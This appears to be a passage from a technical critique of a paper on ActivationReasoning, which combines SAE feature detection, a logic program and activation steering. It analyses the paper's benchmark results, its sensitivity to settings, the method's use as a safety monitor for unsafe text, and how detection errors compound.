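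The comparison models were all released between May 2024 and January 2025. Today's models are far more capable, so these results are not evidence that the system would beat them. GPT-4o also answered without writing out its steps, which is a severe handicap on a five-step deduction.

### The logic program does the reasoning

ActivationReasoning's PrOntoQA score hardly changes with the number of steps because a logic program carries them out instead of the language model, and it makes no mistakes however long the chain is. The rest of the system only has to recognise what the question is about and write one of two words, and neither task gets harder as steps are added. A model that carried out each step itself with 90% reliability would get every step of a five-step chain right only 59% of the time.

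A separate program does the deduction, so it is misleading for Helff and colleagues to describe the method as reasoning in the model's latent space, meaning inside its activations. They show that a program can take its starting facts from SAE features and send an answer back through steering, but not that SAE features make a language model better at logic.

The system also had an advantage in its input, because the logic program received exact rules while the other models received English sentences. Helff and colleagues therefore ran a control that gave the instruction-tuned models the same rules as text, written as a Python dictionary. These models scored near chance on PrOntoQA, so having the rules was not enough to solve the problems. But the dictionary format may have been hard to use, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 71.0% on one-step problems when given the English sentences.

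This control gives the models the same information but not the logic program. A better test would run the program and print its answer, with no steering. When a problem's rules are complete and correct, the program always gets the right answer once it has the question. Any gap between that version and the full system would be accuracy lost by routing the answer through the model's activations. The wrong answers on PrOntoQA (5% to 6.5% of the total) probably come from errors in detection or steering.

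#### Sampled chains of thought

In another control, Helff and colleagues had the instruction-tuned Llama model write four chains of thought per question, then combined the four answers. This reached 91.3% on Rail2Country with named colours, compared with 74.7% for ActivationReasoning with Llama. Better prompting of the same model can therefore sometimes help more than adding rules and steering.

In one comparison, the sampled answers used about 11 million tokens, while ActivationReasoning used about 2,000. ActivationReasoning took 0.37 seconds per Rail2Country question, compared with 1.65 seconds for a single chain of thought and 15 seconds for the DeepSeek model. It took about 3.4 times as long as the plain model, which needed 0.11 seconds, although Helff and colleagues call it only marginally slower.

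### Where the errors come from in Rail2Country

Helff and colleagues report colour detection on Rail2Country separately from the final answer, which helps to locate errors. When the text named the colours, ActivationReasoning detected them all in both models. Llama still gave the right country only 74.7% of the time, so most of its errors must arise after detection.

The scores for individual countries suggest that steering is the main cause. The reported percentages are consistent with 20 questions for each of 15 countries. On that count, Llama got 76 questions wrong, and 65 of these were about four countries: Austria, Nigeria, Egypt and Spain. Gemma used the same rules and got all 80 questions about these countries right, so the rules evidently did not cause Llama's errors on them.

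ActivationReasoning made Llama worse on three of the four countries. Llama's correct answers fell from 40 to 14 out of 40 for Egypt and Spain combined, and from 5 to 0 out of 20 for Austria. Some of the original correct answers may have been luck, because the plain model scored 100% on five countries and 0% on six, as if it defaulted to a few answers. But a system with perfect colour detection and correct rules should not get these questions wrong after the plain model got them right, unless pushing the model towards the right answer sometimes has a different effect.

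#### The order of the colours

A flag depends on both its colours and their order. The printed rules are plain conjunctions, which ignore order, so the rule for France is the same as the one for the Netherlands. The paper's illustration maps red, white and blue, in that order, to France, although that is the order of the Dutch flag.

Germany and Belgium also share their three colours, as do Italy, Hungary and Bulgaria. A system that used only the set of colours could get at most one country right in each of these three groups. The other eight countries have unique sets, so its accuracy could not exceed 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. Both models scored higher than this, Gemma by a wide margin, so the system must also use information about the colours' order. The program may use the positions of the detected colours. Alternatively, the language model may choose between the candidates, since it still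 reads the description of the train.

Confusion over order might explain Gemma's main failure. It got only 15% of the German trains right but 100% of the Belgian ones, and German trains account for 17 of its 19 errors. This would happen if the system sometimes treated Germany and Belgium as a tie and chose Belgium. But it separated Italy, Hungary and Bulgaria perfectly, so order can't have been missing altogether.

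#### Colours described by similes

In the harder version, the text might describe a car as "like a tomato" or "like fresh snow" instead of red or white. Helff and colleagues defined the concepts using only texts that named the colours. A plain SAE feature missed every simile in both models, while ActivationReasoning's weighted averages detected 93.0% of them in Llama and 91.2% in Gemma. This is the paper's best evidence that combining features makes concept detection less fragile. The feature with the largest gap probably responds to the word "red", while some lower-ranked features respond to red things more generally.

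The detection scores don't include false alarms on other kinds of text, though. A detector that treats "tomato" as evidence of red is useful for describing trains, but it might also activate on a recipe, where the colour is irrelevant.

One detection error seems to affect the answers. Gemma detected yellow only 12% of the time when the text said "like a banana", but every time for sunflowers and lemons. If the three similes were equally common, it would have detected yellow about 71% of the time. Its accuracy was similar, between 70% and 75%, on Romania, Spain and Belgium, whose flags all contain yellow. Mongolia's flag is red, blue and red, and Gemma got only 20% of Mongolia's trains right despite detecting every simile for red, so failure to detect red can't explain those errors.

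### How sensitive the system is to its settings

Helff and colleagues varied the main settings for Gemma on PrOntoQA. They describe performance as stable across a broad range of settings, but their own results for one-step problems don't support this:

| Setting | Values tried | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Features per concept | 3 / 5 / 7 / 9 / 11 | 38.1 / 59.3 / 93.6 / 92.0 / 81.5 |
| Features kept per token | 1 / 2 / 3 | 81.5 / 93.6 / 65.7 |
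| Steering strength α | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.6 | 32.7 / 75.8 / 93.6 / 78.0 / 34.4 |

The system works here partly because it discards nearly all the features the SAE detects. Keeping three features per token instead of two reduced accuracy by 28 points. The third feature is weaker by definition, and it presumably belongs to the wrong concept often enough to cause errors. Rewording also changes the weaker active features most easily.

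Steering has a similarly narrow useful range. Changing α by 0.1 in either direction lowered accuracy by at least 15 points. At α = 0.2, accuracy was below the unsteered base model's 48.5%. An accuracy of 33% on true-or-false questions means that the model either answered neither "true" nor "false" on many questions or favoured wrong answers. The detection threshold mattered much less, since the automatic threshold and a hand-tuned one gave nearly identical results.

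The percentages in these tests are multiples of 0.05, which fits sets of 2,000 questions, the same size as the test sets. If Helff and colleagues chose the best settings on the test questions themselves, the reported accuracy is somewhat too high. The paper also describes the Gemma set-up as using two features per concept and seven per token, but these numbers are swapped, since the results above favour seven per concept and two per token.

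Moving the SAE to a nearby layer barely changed the score. On Rail2Country with named colours, the system scored 93.7% at layer 18 and 93.3% at layer 22, compared with 93.7% at layer 20 in the main experiment. However, Helff and colleagues used different steering strengths at the two new layers (0.8 and 0.7), so the test doesn't show that one strength works across layers.

### ProverQA and problems in more natural language

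ProverQA asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. In one problem, a cat called Snuggles is a good tracker, and every cat that is a good tracker helps its owner and receives rewards. The question is whether "Snuggles does not help her owner" is true. The rules given to the program include

∀x (good_tracker(x) → help_owner(x) ∧ receive_rewards(x))

where ∀x means "for every x". Putting Snuggles in place of x gives help_owner(Snuggles), so the statement is false. These rules record which animal each fact is about, which the simpler PrOntoQA rules could not do.

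ActivationReasoning's program again receives the context as formal rules, so the natural wording is less of a challenge than it seems. The experiment doesn't test translating ordinary sentences into correct logic, which is often the hardest part of using a logic program on real text. It tests whether the system can recognise the statement in the question and write one of three answers.

Both models scored above 90% on easy and medium problems and about 70% on hard ones. Their scores differ by no more than 1.2 points at any level, although they use different SAEs. This suggests that the lower scores on hard problems have a common cause, plausibly the logic program. Simple forward chaining can't reason backwards from a false conclusion. Given "if it rains, the ground is wet" and "the ground is not wet", it won't infer that it did not rain unless someone adds the rule "if the ground is not wet,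 it did not rain". A problem that needs this step would wrongly come out as uncertain.

The steering was also far stronger here. Llama needed α = 0.5 for "True" and "False" but 4.0 for "Uncertain", and Gemma used 10.0. Adding a steering vector ten times as long as the activation, at right angles to it, turns the activation by 84 degrees. The result points almost exactly along the steering direction and keeps little of what the model had computed at that token. This is acceptable when the answer is a single word, but it could not guide a longer explanation, because the model would need the overwritten information.

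### Detecting unsafe text

The BeaverTails experiment uses the system as a safety monitor. The data cover 14 kinds of harm, such as terrorism and privacy violations, each with a rule of the form "terrorism → unsafe". Helff and colleagues used about 3,700 training examples to define the concepts for Llama 3.1 8B, then measured how well the "unsafe" proposition separated safe from unsafe text in 3,000 other examples. The scores are balanced accuracies, so guessing would give 50%.

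| Method | Hate speech | Misinformation | Terrorism | Privacy | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE feature | 52.9 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 58.5 | 57.9 |
| Single feature, ActivationReasoning | 74.8 | 51.2 | 52.2 | 85.1 | 73.4 |
| Five features, weighted | 79.7 | 51.1 | 72.4 | 89.3 | 79.2 |
| Decision tree | 70.7 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 83.0 |

Logic can't explain these gains, because the rules only output "unsafe" when any harm is detected. The second row scores 15.5 points higher than the first, although both use one feature per concept. The first row uses the most active feature, while the second uses the feature with the largest gap between positive and negative examples and a tuned threshold. The decision trees add further training on the same labels.

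Decision trees did best overall but not on hate speech, where they scored 9 points below the weighted average. That is surprising because Helff and colleagues use hate speech to explain why a concept might need a tree. No method did well on misinformation, possibly because the relevant information is missing from the SAE or spread over many weak features.

The paper's tables don't include the obvious comparison, a linear probe trained on the same labels. Probes had matched or beaten SAE features as detectors in other work, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer SAE features for known kinds of harm. The logic program would work equally well with probes, and Helff and colleagues say their framework doesn't depend on SAEs. The experiment measures only detection, so it is not evidence that the system can prevent a model from writing unsafe text.

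### How detection errors combine

A logic program turns small detection errors into wrong conclusions in ways that depend on the rule. Take the rule for the Golden Gate Bridge, which needs three concepts. Suppose each has one feature that stays active on a paraphrase with probability 0.585, the average for rare features in the largest GPT-2 SAE that Huang and colleagues tested. If the errors are independent, the system finds all three concepts with probability

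0.585³ = 0.20

so a correct rule would fail on four paraphrases out of five. If each concept has four such features and any one of them is enough, the probability of finding one concept is 1 − 0.415⁴ = 0.970, and the probability of finding all three is

0.970³ = 0.91

The extra features also bring more false alarms. Suppose each feature is wrongly active 2% of the time, and consider a sentence that mentions San Francisco and the USA but no bridge. The rule applies wrongly if the system detects the first two concepts and also "finds" a bridge:

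| | One feature per concept | Any of four features |
|---|---|---|
| All three concepts present, rule applies correctly | 20% | 91% |
| Bridge absent, rule applies wrongly | 0.7% | 7.3% |

So the success rate rises by a factor of about 4.5, while the false-alarm rate on such near misses rises by a factor of about 10. Requiring two of the four features would be a compromise.

Features for the same concept probably don't fail independently, because they often respond to similar words. A paraphrase that switches off one may switch off the others. In the worst case all four fail together, and the success rate returns to 20%. The benefit of a group therefore depends on whether its features respond to different evidence. For example, one might respond to the word "bridge", another to famous landmarks and a third to river crossings. A team could measure this by counting how often the features fail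 on the same paraphrases.

A rule that any one of several features can trigger accumulates false alarms, as an OR of several steering conditions does. If each of the 14 harm detectors in BeaverTails wrongly activated on 5% of safe texts, and the errors were independent, the combined monitor would reject 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, of safe texts. Longer chains of rules don't add false detections as long as every rule is correct, but they can draw more false conclusions from each one. One false detection at the start of the PrOntoQA example would have produced 24 false conclusions.

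### Other ways to connect rules and activations

*The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation* (Kalajdzievski) builds a form of logical implication into a model. It uses concept vectors, which are directions in the model's activations that represent concepts, to make the model produce a chosen behaviour. The method is closer to conditional steering, which adds a refusal direction when a prompt matches a condition, than to a program that chains many rules. A single implication can fail in fewer ways than a chain, but it can't derive facts for other rules to use.

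Systems such as DeepProbLog instead build logical constraints into a network that can be trained as a whole. Training can then use a wrong conclusion to help correct the detector that caused it. ActivationReasoning has no such feedback, so its rules and detectors stay as users defined them, but users can change a rule without retraining the language model or the SAE.

Helff and colleagues also suggest replacing the true-or-false propositions with probabilities. Suppose the detectors for "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" are 90%, 80% and 60% confident. With a cutoff of 50%, the current program would accept all three and treat the Golden Gate Bridge as certain. A probabilistic program that assumed the three were independent would give it a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 43%, and could leave the model's answer unchanged. This would work only if the detectors' confidence matched how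 often they are right, on reworded text as well as on the examples used to define the concepts.
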